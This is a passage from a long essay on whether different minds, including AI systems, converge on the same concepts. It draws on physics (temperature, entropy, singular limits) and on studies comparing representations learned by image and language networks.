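The physicist Lee Smolin, who wrote *Temporal relationalism*, suggests that even the basic laws of physics evolve. In one of his proposals, new universes form inside black holes, and their physical constants differ slightly from those of the parent universe, so universes that produce many black holes become common. If he is right, agents in distant epochs might find different laws. An AI and its designers live in the same epoch, so this gives them no reason to disagree.

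In *Law without law* (2020), the physicist Markus Müller starts from an observer's states instead of assuming a shared external world. He represents each state as a string of bits, and the next state is more probable if short computer programs can generate it as a continuation of the earlier ones. He proves that such an observer will probably come to see a world with simple, probabilistic laws. Under further conditions, the probability of a second observer's future in the first observer's world matches the probability that the second observer will actually experience it.

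Müller then derives agreement between observers, and this agreement can fail if the conditions don't hold. It concerns only the probabilities of experiences, so it doesn't imply that two observers will find the same kinds. Alice and Bob, for example, agreed about every thermometer reading and still had different ideas of temperature.

### Local laws on a fundamental base

Gómez Sánchez defends the view that many laws are local but all of them come from fundamental physics. She defines a *modal neighbourhood* as all the possible worlds that obey the actual laws of physics and closely resemble ours at some time in a chosen period. In one of these worlds, a bird in Antarctica flies slightly slower today than in ours. A regularity is *crystallized* if it belongs to the set of statements that best summarises the neighbourhood, balancing accuracy, informativeness and simplicity.

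"All ravens are black" probably passes the test, because small changes to the world this century wouldn't affect the colour of ravens. A small change long before ravens evolved might have, so the regularity was once fragile and has since become stable. The claim about the silver coins fails, because the coins' owner could easily have found a penny on the way to work. The test also rules out flukes. If ordinary coins happened to land heads 90% of the time in some region, small changes to the throws would bring the figure back towards 50%.

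Gómez Sánchez conjectures that agents do better if they treat crystallized regularities, but not fragile ones, as fixed when they plan. Someone who knows that caffeine keeps people awake can use it to finish an essay. If they also treat "I get sleepy at 10 p.m." as fixed, they won't bother making the coffee that could break the pattern. If this is right, an AI that shared our surroundings would have a practical reason to find many of the same regularities we do.

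How similar its summary would be depends on what counts as simple. Her account favours natural vocabulary, but she leaves open whether a property's naturalness is basic, comes from physics, or depends on people's interests and psychology. If it depends on psychology, two agents could summarise the same neighbourhood in different terms. *On Gomez Sanchez on naturalness and laws*, a response to another of her papers, observes that aliens or fish with different senses might find human colour categories gerrymandered.

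That response also shows how hard it is to build natural categories from short definitions. Suppose a "chaven" is anything that is a cherry or a raven, and "reck" applies to red cherries and black ravens. The single law "all chavens are reck" then replaces "all cherries are red" and "all ravens are black". The new terms are easy to define and the list of laws gets shorter, but hardly anyone would call chavens a natural kind.

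### Laws relative to a vocabulary

Lewis faced an extreme form of this problem. On his theory, the laws belong to the true system of statements that best balances simplicity with strength, which is how much the system rules out. But suppose the predicate F applies to all and only the things in worlds exactly like ours. "Everything is F" is extremely simple and rules out every world that differs from ours, so it would be the best system, and every truth would follow from the laws. To prevent this, Lewis allowed only predicates for perfectly natural properties.

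Jonathan Cohen and Craig Callender object that scientists could then do everything right and still miss the laws. For example, Murray Gell-Mann's system for organising particles led physicists to posit fractional electric charges, and nothing guarantees that fractional charge is perfectly natural in Lewis's sense. Cohen and Callender instead make laws relative to a chosen vocabulary. Physics has one best system and biology has another, and neither contains the laws in any absolute sense. Two agents with the same vocabulary and standards would find the same laws in the same facts, but the theory gives no reason to expect them to choose the same vocabulary.

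Sider (2024), in *Accept no substitutes*, replies that the risk of missing the laws is just the ordinary risk that science gets things wrong. He thinks making laws relative to a vocabulary has much worse consequences. If laws are relative, so are claims about causes and about what would have happened in other circumstances. Nearly every other concept involves causes, even the concept of a chair. Since any vocabulary is allowed, including one with F as its only word, hardly any ordinary statement would be true except relative to some vocabulary.

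Sider compares relativism about laws with the view that beauty is relative to a community's standards. There is a plain fact about which standards a community uses, so its members can be right or wrong by those standards. A relativist about laws might hope for the same local objectivity because all scientists use the same vocabulary. Sider replies that which vocabulary people use depends partly on causes, so the claim that scientists all use the same one would be relative too.

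His argument is strong against a theory that allows every vocabulary, but agents can't use every vocabulary. To tell whether something is F, an agent would first have to know that its whole world is exactly like ours. Limits on information and computation therefore rule out F as a working concept, whether or not nature has a fundamental level. These limits still allow both the carpenter's cedar and the botanist's cypress family, so two agents could choose differently between them.

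## Who chooses the large-scale variables

A gas is the best case for natural abstractions, because it is hard to see how anyone could predict the behavior of the air in a sealed room without something equivalent to its temperature. By contrast, a carpenter and a botanist sort trees differently because they want different things. Critics of the natural abstraction hypothesis argue that even for a gas, someone has to choose the large-scale variables, because the physics leaves the choice open.

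### Why distant parts of a gas share a temperature

Wentworth and Lorell consider a gas in equilibrium in a fixed container, and an observer who doesn't yet know its temperature. The observer could find it by measuring any small chunk of the gas. A cubic millimetre of air contains about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ molecules. If the observer could measure all their speeds, chance variation among the molecules would shift the estimate by only one or two millionths of a degree. A cubic millimetre on the other side of the room would give the same answer, so the temperature is redundant.

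The temperature also mediates between the chunks, which means that once the observer knows it, they can learn almost nothing more about the molecules in one chunk from the molecules in the other. Collisions have scrambled everything else the chunks once had in common. The chunks do have to be some distance apart, because if they touch, a molecule that leaves one enters the other.

The apparatus determines which variables two chunks share, whatever the observer prefers. If gas and heat can leak in and out of a cylinder, distant chunks inside it share a temperature, a pressure and a density, any two of which determine the third. Two cylinders that push against each other through a sliding, insulated wall end up at the same pressure but can keep different temperatures. If the wall is instead fixed and made of metal, they end up at the same temperature but can keep different pressures.

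Chaos also limits how much better instruments can improve an observer's predictions. Because each collision roughly doubles any error, an instrument a million times more precise would extend a prediction of one molecule's velocity by only about twenty collisions, or three billionths of a second. An agent would need almost perfect knowledge of every molecule to make predictions much further ahead that are better than the usual spread of velocities at that temperature, and anything less would barely help.

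Most things people care about are less tidy. No law of physics conserves windows, for example, and nothing scrambles all the other details of a street. Even some researchers who share Wentworth's hope suspect that a definition loose enough to include windows would also include a huge number of other abstractions, and that a mind's design, training and aims would determine which ones it used.

### Counting the states of a gas

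The most direct challenge to the gas example concerns entropy. In statistical mechanics, the entropy of a gas is S = k ln W, where W is the number of detailed states that fit its large-scale description and k is a constant. But in classical physics, positions and momenta vary continuously, so infinitely many states fit. To get a finite number, physicists divide the space of possible positions and momenta into cells and count the cells. This is a form of *coarse-graining*, or grouping many detailed states into fewer large-scale ones. Classical physics doesn't fix the size of the cells, so the critics conclude that the supposedly natural variables depend on someone's choice.

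A short calculation shows that temperature doesn't depend on the cell size. Suppose a gas has N atoms and total energy E, the states with that energy fill a volume Γ(E), and each atom's cell has volume a. The number of cells is then Γ(E)/aᴺ, so

S = k ln Γ(E) − N k ln a

Temperature is defined by how fast entropy rises as the gas gains energy at constant volume: 1/T = dS/dE. The second term doesn't contain E, so changing the cell size adds a constant to the entropy without changing the temperature. For a gas of single atoms, Γ(E) is proportional to E^(3N/2), which gives 1/T = 3Nk/2E for any value of a.

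Heating one mole of helium (about 6 × 10²³ atoms) by one degree at constant volume, starting from 300 K and ordinary pressure, takes 12.47 joules.

| Cell size | Entropy at 300 K (J/K) | Rise in entropy on heating (J/K) | Heat divided by rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 126.3 | 0.0415 | 300.5 K |
| Half the standard | 132.0 | 0.0415 | 300.5 K |
| A tenth of the standard | 145.4 | 0.0415 | 300.5 K |

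The last column gives the average temperature during the heating. Changing the cell size doesn't change the pressure, for the same reason. The standard cell size comes from quantum mechanics and is Planck's constant cubed for each atom, so it isn't arbitrary either.

Someone could also group the states of the gas only by whether one particular molecule is in the left half of the room. The physics permits this, but the grouping would be useless for predicting anything once the air had mixed. Very few of the countless ways to group the states produce variables that predict each other.

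The critics also point out that entropy doesn't increase if one calculates it from the exact probabilities of every detailed state. Similarly, milk stirred into coffee keeps the same volume, but stirring draws it out into threads too fine to see, so the cup looks evenly brown. The increase in entropy does therefore depend on an observer being unable to see the threads. But every observer with finite eyesight eventually loses sight of them, and sharper eyesight only delays this.

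### Differences that only some observers can use

The physicist E. T. Jaynes gave a better reason to think that entropy depends on the observer. Suppose there are two kinds of argon that no known experiment can tell apart. Someone removes a partition between half a mole of one and half a mole of the other. As far as any physicist can tell, nothing has happened and the entropy is the same as before.

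Then someone discovers a membrane that lets only one of the gases through. With the right membranes, each gas could have pushed a piston as it spread into the other's half. A physicist who knows this would calculate that removing the partition raised the entropy by 5.76 joules per kelvin. At 300 K, that wasted up to 1.7 kilojoules of work, enough to lift a kilogram about 175 metres. Jaynes concluded that a gas has an entropy only relative to the variables an experimenter can measure and control.

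This dependence is more serious than the choice of cell size, because the second physicist has a useful variable that the first lacks. It still isn't a matter of opinion, since anyone with the membranes could extract the work. The two physicists also agree about the temperature and the pressure. The second can recover the first's description by ignoring the difference between the two kinds of argon, though the first can't recover the second's.

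An AI with better instruments than ours might be in the second physicist's position. It could then express our concepts in its own terms, which is the direction of translation an alignment plan mainly needs. But it could also act on differences that people can't detect, and a goal written in human terms might not cover them.

Measuring a system can also change it. A small glass thermometer at room temperature cools a hot bath by less than a thousandth of a degree, but it might cool a thimbleful of the same water by about three degrees. Observers whose instruments are large compared with a system can't assume that measuring its temperature leaves it unchanged. People and AI systems that use similar instruments would face much the same limits.

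### What temperature needs from the rest of physics

The laws that govern molecules allow every motion to happen in reverse, so milk that has spread through coffee could gather back into a drop. To explain why people see only the spreading, physicists usually assume that the universe began with extraordinarily low entropy, an assumption that the philosopher David Albert calls the Past Hypothesis. The philosopher John Earman doubts that it makes sense in general relativity and has called it "not even false". The critics say that if the behaviour of a gas depends on how the universe began, its large-scale variables aren't properties of the gas alone.

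The assumption helps to explain how a gas came to be out of equilibrium. Once the gas has settled down, two distant chunks of it share a temperature whatever happened at the Big Bang. The settling isn't permanent, because an isolated gas eventually returns close to any earlier state, as the mathematician Ernst Zermelo objected in the 1890s. But even if a box held only 100 molecules, reshuffled every second, they would all be in the left half only about once every 4 × 10²² years.

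The low-entropy past matters more for concepts like footprints and photographs, which are evidence of earlier events only because the past was so orderly. But people and AI systems have the same past, so it gives them no reason to disagree about footprints.

Another objection is that the gas is a special case. The philosopher Jos Uffink stresses that a standard derivation of equilibrium assumes particles that don't interact, which is roughly true of thin gases but false of liquids and solids. But liquids and solids have temperatures too. The concept of temperature works in many places where this derivation fails, which seems to count in the concept's favour. Two spoonfuls from a well-stirred pan of soup satisfy the conditions for a natural latent about as well as two chunks of air.

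Star clusters are one exception. Every star in a cluster pulls on every other, so the cluster's energy isn't simply the sum of the energies of its parts. When a cluster loses energy, its stars speed up, and in that sense it gets hotter. An agent that had studied only bedrooms would need new ideas to understand this.

Temperature also has no single physical basis. In a gas of atoms, it is proportional to the average energy of their motion, but the radiation in a hot oven also has a temperature, and it consists of massless photons. The critics ask what temperature summarizes if it isn't any one property of the particles.

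The definition 1/T = dS/dE, where S is entropy and E is energy, applies to radiation as well as to matter. Radiation in a box of volume V has energy bVT⁴ and entropy (4/3)bVT³, where b is a constant. If the temperature rises by a small amount dT, the energy rises by 4bVT³ dT and the entropy by 4bVT² dT, and dividing the second by the first gives 1/T. When two bodies exchange energy, it flows until this ratio is the same in both, whatever they are made of. An agent could therefore work out an oven's temperature from either the air or the radiation inside it. Temperature's many physical bases are a problem for anyone who defines it as the motion of atoms, but redundancy requires only that the same value can be worked out from different parts of the world, even if the methods differ.

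### Theories that don't join smoothly

Some of the critics' best examples come from cases where one theory of physics fails and another is needed. When a lamp shines into a cup of coffee, a bright curve called a caustic appears on the surface, where rays reflected from the side of the cup crowd together. If light consisted of rays, the curve would be infinitely bright, but light is a wave, so the brightness is finite and faint fringes run alongside the curve.

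The limit in which the wave theory becomes the ray theory is *singular*, meaning that what happens as the wavelength approaches zero differs in kind from what happens at zero. For the simplest kind of caustic, a wavelength a thousand times shorter makes the peak ten times brighter and the fringes a hundred times narrower, and the peak brightness grows without limit as the wavelength shrinks.

The physicist Michael Berry described the pattern as "wave fringes decorating ray singularities". The philosopher Robert Batterman argues in *The Devil in the Details* that understanding such borderline cases requires ideas from both theories, since the rays determine where the fringes gather and the waves determine what they look like. The critics infer that physics is a patchwork of theories for different scales, and that a mind trained at one scale may have no smooth way to reach the concepts that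 suit another.

Suppose Alice thinks of light as rays and Bob thinks of it as waves. At a small distance x from the caustic, on its bright side, Alice calculates a brightness proportional to 1/√x, which is infinite at the caustic. But the total light she calculates for a strip of width w beside the caustic is proportional to √w, which is finite. Bob gets nearly the same total if the strip is much wider than the fringes. So he can translate Alice's claims about where the caustic is and how much light lands on such a strip, but not her claim about the brightness exactly at the caustic, and Alice has nothing that corresponds to his fringes.

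Singular limits therefore show that some quantities don't carry over from one theory to another, and that the more detailed theory may need concepts the other lacks. Other quantities can still carry over. If Alice had built a machine to put as much light as possible on a strip, that goal would still make sense after the discovery that light behaves as a wave. A goal of maximising peak brightness might not, because her original theory already assigns infinite brightness to every caustic.

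General relativity and Newton's theory of gravity are related in a similar way. If the speed of light grows without limit, relativity's single measure of spacetime distance splits into separate measures of space and time. To state this limit exactly, mathematicians had to rewrite Newton's theory in a geometric form. The philosopher Samuel Fletcher has shown that whether the limit holds depends on which quantities one wants to approximate well. Similarly, a guarantee that two agents' concepts match has to specify what the concepts are about, which is why Wentworth and Lorell's theorem starts from particular observations.

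Words can also change their meaning between theories, as the philosopher Paul Feyerabend argued. In Newton's physics, the mass of an object is the sum of the masses of its parts, but in relativity a hydrogen atom has about one part in 70 million less mass than a separate proton and electron. So "mass" doesn't mean exactly the same thing in both theories, though the difference is too small to matter in everyday weighing.

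### Choosing what to average

The critics also point out that the renormalisation group, the method of repeatedly averaging over fine details, requires a physicist to decide how to group the details, where to stop and which small terms to ignore. They grant that very different materials can end up with the same large-scale behaviour, but say this is true only for certain ways of grouping.

A simple way to test this is to repeatedly combine waits for Geiger counter clicks. Adding their deviations from the average in threes and dividing by √3 leads to the same bell curve as adding them in pairs and dividing by √2, because the lopsidedness (skewness) after n waits is 2/√n however they are grouped. But if only the longer of two waits is kept at each step, the results approach a different curve, and their lopsidedness never falls below about 1.14.

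The critics are right that the result depends on the procedure, but it depends less than they suggest. Many procedures give the same answer, and where the answers differ, the procedures are usually answering different questions. A water company may want to know a river's total flow over a century, while an engineer building a dam wants to know the height of the worst flood. They can choose which quantity to study, but not which curve fits it.

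Experiments also provide a check that doesn't depend on any grouping. As a fluid approaches its critical point, the difference in density between liquid and vapour shrinks as roughly the 0.33 power of the distance from the critical temperature. In certain magnets, the magnetisation fades with the same power. Experimenters can measure both without using the renormalisation group.

### Agents with different aims

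If choosing variables largely means choosing questions, agents with different aims might still form different concepts. The essay *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that two systems will share abstractions only if they have similar sensors, environments, constraints and goals.

The essay's main example is a game on a six-by-six grid of pixels, each randomly black or white. A player moves a cursor around the grid and can flip the pixel under it. One player scores for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. Another scores for white pixels around the rim and black ones in the middle four-by-four square. With unlimited memory, either player could store a separate rule for each of the 36 pixels. With limited memory, the first would do better to think in terms of top and bottom, and the second in terms of rim and middle.

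These concepts are unrelated. Eight of the eighteen pixels in each half belong to the middle square, so knowing which half a pixel is in gives no information about whether it is in the middle. But the game is an unusually favourable case for the essay's argument, because the pixels start out random and independent. They contain no pattern for the players to find, and only the scoring rules give the players a reason to group them.

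A reader proposed putting both players on the same board. Each would then have to predict the other, so the first player would have a reason to learn about the middle and the rim. Similarly, people who live alongside an AI are part of its environment, and their concepts affect what they do, so the AI has a reason to model those concepts. But this isn't a reason to use them in its own goals.

The essay also compares a colour camera with a black-and-white one, which gives a system no way to form the concept of blue. A defender of the hypothesis replied that differences in sensors matter less as agents become more capable. People can't see infrared or radio waves, but they have built instruments that detect both. The defender added that agents with different goals should still converge if those goals require general-purpose abilities, and that it would count against the hypothesis if they didn't.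 The hypothesis is therefore testable, but the behaviour of simple systems is weak evidence for or against it.

Wentworth gives a reason to expect general-purpose goals to have this effect. If a player finds out how to win a board game only near the end, their best strategy until then is to gather resources and learn whatever might be useful later. An agent in that position would track many more features of the world than its final goal requires.

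Pressure is a harder test, because an agent might care only about where one particular molecule is. In a bedroom of 30 cubic metres, the chance of finding the molecule in any given litre is about 1 in 30,000, and knowing the pressure doesn't change that. Wentworth first replied that pressure, volume and temperature would still summarise everything the agent could predict. That is true, but the person who raised the case pointed out that pressure doesn't help predict where the molecule is.

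Wentworth then accepted that natural summaries depend on what an observer can detect, but maintained that capable observers can extend their senses until they detect much the same things. Both seem partly right. The agent has no use for pressure, but caring about the molecule doesn't give it a better variable, because chaos destroys the information such a variable would need. The agent would have to follow the molecule continuously or attach something to it. Agents' aims can thus affect which available summaries they learn, and sometimes lead them to change the world so that new ones become available.

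### Which parts of the world to compare

An observer also has to decide what counts as a part. In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) object that every definition of a natural abstraction relies on dividing a system into variables, and that simple changes to those variables can make the shared information disappear.

Their example is a pair of particles that are always on the same side of a line. Suppose, for instance, that a coin toss puts both particles near +10 centimetres or both near −10. Each then strays from that point by about a centimetre, independently and according to a bell curve. Either particle's position reveals the result of the toss, so the positions share one bit. But a physicist could equally well describe the pair by its average position and the distance between the particles. The distance depends only on how the particles strayed, and in this case it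 is independent of the average. The new variables therefore share no bits, even though they describe the same situation.

This is a serious objection, because Wentworth and Lorell assume that both agents divide what they observe the same way. Wentworth replies that the world gives agents strong reason to prefer one division. Causes act locally, so it makes sense to group nearby things into parts and compare parts that are far apart. A variable that mixes five distant patches of the world would be a strange choice, and an agent's senses don't normally supply one. Within each part, agents can use whatever variables they like, because relabelling what is inside a part doesn't change what it shares with another.

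Chan and colleagues remained doubtful. Physicists often describe a large group of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's distance from it, which seems reasonable but isn't local. They also noted that many small, local changes of variables on overlapping patches can add up to a global one.

Wentworth's reply seems good for the two particles, because someone who uses their average position still has to find out where each one is, and light from each arrives separately. The reply is weaker for other kinds of data. For instance, each signal a magnetic resonance scanner records combines contributions from a whole slice of the body, and a computer turns the signals into a picture. An AI trained on the raw signals would have to discover that the slice contains different locations. It is also unclear what the separate patches would be for a concept like inflation or fairness.

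Locality matters because information that travels far has to pass through everything in between. Suppose a row of people pass along a yes or a no, and each mishears 1% of the time. The correlation between the first message and the last is 0.13 after 100 people and about two billionths after 1,000. If each person instead sends seven copies and the next goes with the majority, the correlation after 1,000 people is still 0.9993. Over long distances, then, information tends to survive almost intact or not at all, and it survives when it exists in many copies.

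The distance at which information must still matter is partly a choice. Chan and colleagues discuss the example of a gear's rotation speed, which can be worked out from any small patch of the gear and matters to someone standing a few feet away. In another galaxy, it is as irrelevant as the motion of a single atom. They objected that the early theorems applied only at infinite distance, where hardly any everyday concept would remain relevant. The 2025 theorem on natural latents avoids this problem by giving explicit errors for finite systems, but someone still has to choose the distance. People and an AI that deal with gears at similar distances would have little reason to choose very differently.

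This reply doesn't require a lowest level of nature. If each molecule contained smaller particles, and those contained smaller ones without end, the information would still have to cross the room. A lowest level also wouldn't guarantee locality, since a world could consist of indivisible particles that all affect one another instantly at any distance.

Wentworth's best guess is that a universe with very different physics but a similar arrangement of space and time would have many of the same high-level abstractions as ours. The Game of Life suggests that locality alone may not be enough, and that such a universe might also need something like conservation laws. Each cell in the game responds only to its neighbours, but two gliders can collide and vanish without a trace, so no later observer could tell that they had existed. In our world, conserved quantities like energy make it much harder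 for things to disappear so completely.

Some physicists suspect that space emerges from something that isn't spatial, in which case locality wouldn't be fundamental either. Wentworth's argument would still work if they were right, as long as locality held at the scale of a bedroom. An air molecule would still collide many billions of times while crossing the three metres between the window and the door.

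## How far networks trained on human data agree

Researchers can train two neural networks separately and compare how each encodes the same inputs. Growing similarity between separately trained networks, called *representational convergence*, would be evidence that different minds tend to learn the same summaries. Most of these comparisons use networks trained on photographs that people took and text that people wrote. These networks agree to some extent, though less than early results suggested, and the agreement has more than one possible cause.

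### Measuring similarity

A network encodes an input as a list of numbers, or vector. One network might use 768 numbers for a photograph and another 4,096, and the fifth number in one list has no particular connection to the fifth in the other. So researchers compare which inputs have vectors close together in each network.

The *mutual nearest-neighbour score* does this in four steps:

1. Run the same n inputs through both networks.
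2. For each input, list the k other inputs with the closest vectors in the first network, and make the same list for the second.
3. Count how many inputs appear on both lists and divide by k.
4. Average the result over all n inputs.

If three of a photograph's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both networks, the score for that photograph is 0.3. Networks that place inputs identically score 1. Two unrelated networks would score about k/(n − 1) by chance, where k is the number of neighbours and n is the number of inputs. For ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs, that is just under 0.01. To compare an image network with a language network, researchers give photographs to the first and their captions to the second. The score is high if photographs that are close together in the image network have captions that are close together in the language network.

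*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) uses every pair of inputs, not just close neighbours. To compare two networks, researchers make a table for each one of how similar each input's vector is to every other's, and subtract the averages. CKA measures how well the two tables match, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Neither measure directly tests whether one network's concepts can be translated into another's. Suppose two networks each encode a car as two numbers, one for the direction it faces and one for its make. The first network multiplies the direction by ten, and the second multiplies the make by ten. Car B differs from car A by one unit in direction, and car C differs from car A by one unit in make. In the first network, B is 10 units from A and C is 1 unit away, so C is closer. In the second, the distances are reversed, so B is closer. A's nearest neighbour differs between the networks, but dividing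 the direction by ten and multiplying the make by ten converts the first encoding into the second.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks trained on different data and with different objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of things. On this view, photographs and text are shadows of the same world, and networks recover more of that world as they improve.

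"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first compared 78 image networks and found that those that solved more of a set of 19 tasks were more similar to each other. It then compared image networks with language networks trained only on text, using 1,024 images and their captions from Wikipedia. Two networks scored higher if they shared more of each item's ten nearest neighbours. Nobody knew in advance which layers would correspond, so the paper compared every layer of one network with every layer of the other and kept the highest score. Language networks that were better at predicting text agreed more with the image networks.

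The highest scores were only about 0.16, meaning that an average of 1.6 of the ten neighbours were the same. This is sixteen times the score expected by chance, but far below the maximum of 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a sign of major differences. They preferred nearest neighbours to CKA partly because CKA had shown only a very weak trend, and partly because the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter.

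"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect networks' representations to converge. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and training tends to favour simple solutions.

They also prove convergence in an idealised case. Some networks learn by telling apart pairs of observations that occur close together in time and pairs picked at random. With enough data and a smooth enough world, the best such network gives two observations a and b the similarity

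log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur together. If lightning and thunder each occur in 1% of moments, and occur together in 0.5%, they coincide 50 times as often as they would by chance, and their similarity is ln 50 ≈ 3.9 plus the constant. Now suppose that every event in the world produces exactly one picture and exactly one sentence, and that no two events produce the same one. Pictures then occur together exactly as often as the matching sentences do, so a network trained on pictures and one trained on sentences learn the same similarities.

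Real pictures and sentences don't match up like this. A photograph of lightning shows the shape of the bolt, which a sentence usually leaves out, and no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues suggest that this difference in information limits how far networks can agree. In a preliminary test, longer and more detailed captions raised the scores.

The proof doesn't depend on nature having a lowest level. Huh and colleagues point out that the "events" can be any variable that indexes the observations, with no further physical meaning. Fundamental physics matters to the argument only as a reason to hope that the shared representation is simple, since some scientists think the fundamental laws are simple. That hope would have less support if there were no lowest level.

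*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks tend to agree but calls the Platonic interpretation unmotivated. It objects that a probability distribution over events isn't a representation, so representations can't converge to it. This objection seems right about the slogan, but in the proof, the networks would share a particular table of similarities. The more serious problem is that real data doesn't meet the proof's conditions.

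### Allowing for chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that larger networks could look more similar even if they had learned nothing in common. It identifies two causes: a network's width (how many numbers it uses for each input) and its depth (how many layers it has).

If two networks of width d turn n inputs into unrelated noise, their expected CKA is about d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.16 for a width of 192, 0.50 for 1,024 and 0.89 for 8,192. In a very wide network, random vectors are nearly at right angles, so each input is similar only to itself. Two such networks therefore have nearly the same table of similarities, though neither table contains any information about the inputs. The nearest-neighbour score avoids most of this problem because its chance level depends on k and n, not on the width.

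Depth affects both measures. A network with 24 layers and one with 32 give 768 pairs of layers to compare. The highest of those 768 scores will be higher than a typical one even if all of them are due to chance, and deeper networks provide more pairs to choose from.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the captions, so that each image is paired with a random caption. They then recompute the score for every pair of layers and record the highest. After repeating this many times, they find the threshold that only about 5% of the shuffled results exceed. If the real score is s and the threshold is t, the corrected score is

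(s − t) / (1 − t)

or zero if s is below t. For example, a CKA of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2.

They applied the correction to 204 pairs of image and language networks, using the same 1,024 images and captions as Huh and colleagues. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language network's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and CKA no longer rose systematically with size. For the nearest-neighbour score, the correlation stayed near 0.85. More capable networks therefore agreed more about which images or captions were neighbours, but not about how far apart they were.

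Gröger and colleagues instead propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. This is weaker than the original, because networks that matched on all distances would also match on neighbours. Gröger and colleagues present the missing global trend as a lack of evidence for global convergence, not as proof that it doesn't happen.

### Coarse and fine agreement

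Whether a neighbourhood is local depends on the size of the set. In a set of 1,024 varied Wikipedia images, the nearest neighbour of a hatchback may be some other vehicle. With millions of images, two networks can find good but different matches: an image network can find a car facing the same way, while a language network finds a caption about the same make of car.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested this by searching much larger collections for neighbours of the original 1,024 images and captions. It used the image network DINOv2 and the language network OpenLLaMA.

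| Pairs to search | Score for the ten nearest | Score for the single nearest | Chance level for the ten nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 | 0.0098 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 | 0.0000007 |

The scores in the second row are still far above chance, so the networks do have something in common. But in a collection of 15 million pairs, they share less than 1% of their ten nearest neighbours on average. The size of the collection doesn't fully explain this low overlap, because image networks compared with each other, and language networks compared with each other, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62.

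The agreement between images and text is stable if the number of neighbours grows with the collection so that it always covers the nearest 1%. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%. Koepke and colleagues therefore think that the local agreement in Gröger and colleagues' results was never very local. In their view, the neighbourhood agreement that remained after the correction and the global similarity that disappeared both reflect the same rough agreement about categories. This is a convincing account of the neighbourhoods, since the nearest 1% of a varied collection can consist of things that are only loosely related.

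The trend with ability also depends on how fine the comparison is. In a collection of a million pairs, better language networks no longer agreed more with DINOv2 about the ten nearest neighbours, but they did agree more about the nearest 1%. Even with the original 1,024 pairs, newer language networks did not follow the trend when Koepke and colleagues measured ability by tests of reasoning and knowledge, though they partly followed it on tests closer to text prediction. Koepke and colleagues varied the size of the image network but didn't scale the image and language networks together, so the levelling off might not last if both improve.

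Some disagreement between image and language networks is unavoidable, because a caption usually leaves out details such as which way a car is facing. Wentworth and Lorell's theory would also predict this, since the direction can be recovered only from the photograph and so isn't redundant, unlike the category "car", which can be recovered from either the photograph or the caption. To test whether missing details explained all of the disagreement, Koepke and colleagues gave the language networks captions of up to 500 words. Longer captions improved agreement, but the improvement stopped somewhere between 100 and 250 words. Agreement between images and text then reached only 51 to 58% of the agreement between two image networks, by a measure that compares the rank order of all distances.

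Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of network organise fine details differently. Most of their results fit this conclusion, though the split between coarse and fine details isn't perfectly clean. Within a single category, such as one breed of dog, agreement between images and text was 77 to 85% of the agreement between image networks, a higher share than for the whole collection.

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, dispute the local interpretation for a different reason. They argue that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once, because nearest neighbours are local and ignore exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two, they link all 1,024 inputs for each network into the tree with the smallest total length, which has 1,023 links. They then count the links that two networks'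 trees share, ignoring the lengths. More capable networks shared more links, even after the correction for chance.

The tree captures less global structure than its name suggests, because a shortest tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. These make up at least 512 of the 1,023 links, which may partly explain why the tree scores and the nearest-neighbour scores were so highly correlated (0.968). The main comparison in You et al. also uses only 1,024 pairs, so it doesn't answer the objection about larger collections.

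Their results on distance are more informative. They reduced the weight of each shared neighbour or link according to how much the two networks disagreed about its length. When a 10% disagreement cut the weight to 39%, the neighbour scores kept 39% of their value and the tree scores kept 35%. When even a 1% disagreement cut the weight to 37%, both sets of scores kept less than 6%. A test this strict has to lower scores, but strictness alone doesn't explain why the advantage of more capable networks also faded. This suggests that networks converge on which things are related more than on how closely.

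In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) explain this by suggesting that each vector is roughly a sum of parts, one for each attribute of the object. A lighthouse might be the sum of parts for "tower", "coast" and "white". Two networks could represent these attributes by different vectors and give them different weights, and so disagree about distances. But both would still place a lighthouse near other things that share most of its attributes.

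To test this, they rewrote each vector as a combination of a few features from a list of 16,384, learned separately for each network. Networks usually agreed more afterward, especially when one was trained on images and the other on text. This fits their explanation, but it doesn't establish that the features are the basic units of a network's computation. None of their models had more than 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

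Networks that learn from the same kind of data agree in much finer detail. In Koepke and colleagues' tests, six language networks from different families ordered the distances within categories almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. Koepke and colleagues also cite work by Jha and colleagues (2025) on translating text embeddings, which are vectors that represent whole passages, from one system to another without examples of the same passage in both.

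The translation relies on *cycle consistency*, meaning that a vector translated into the other system and back should return to where it started. A translator could meet this condition by scrambling the passages and then unscrambling them, so the translated vectors must also resemble real vectors in the other system. If the two collections have similar and sufficiently irregular shapes, there is only one good way to fit them together. Huh and colleagues had predicted that convergence would make such translation possible, so its success is some of the best evidence for their hypothesis. However, this result covers only translation between text systems. Koepke and colleagues note that attempts to match images with text in this way have relied on restricted settings, such as sets of 100 categories.

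### What the matching activity is about

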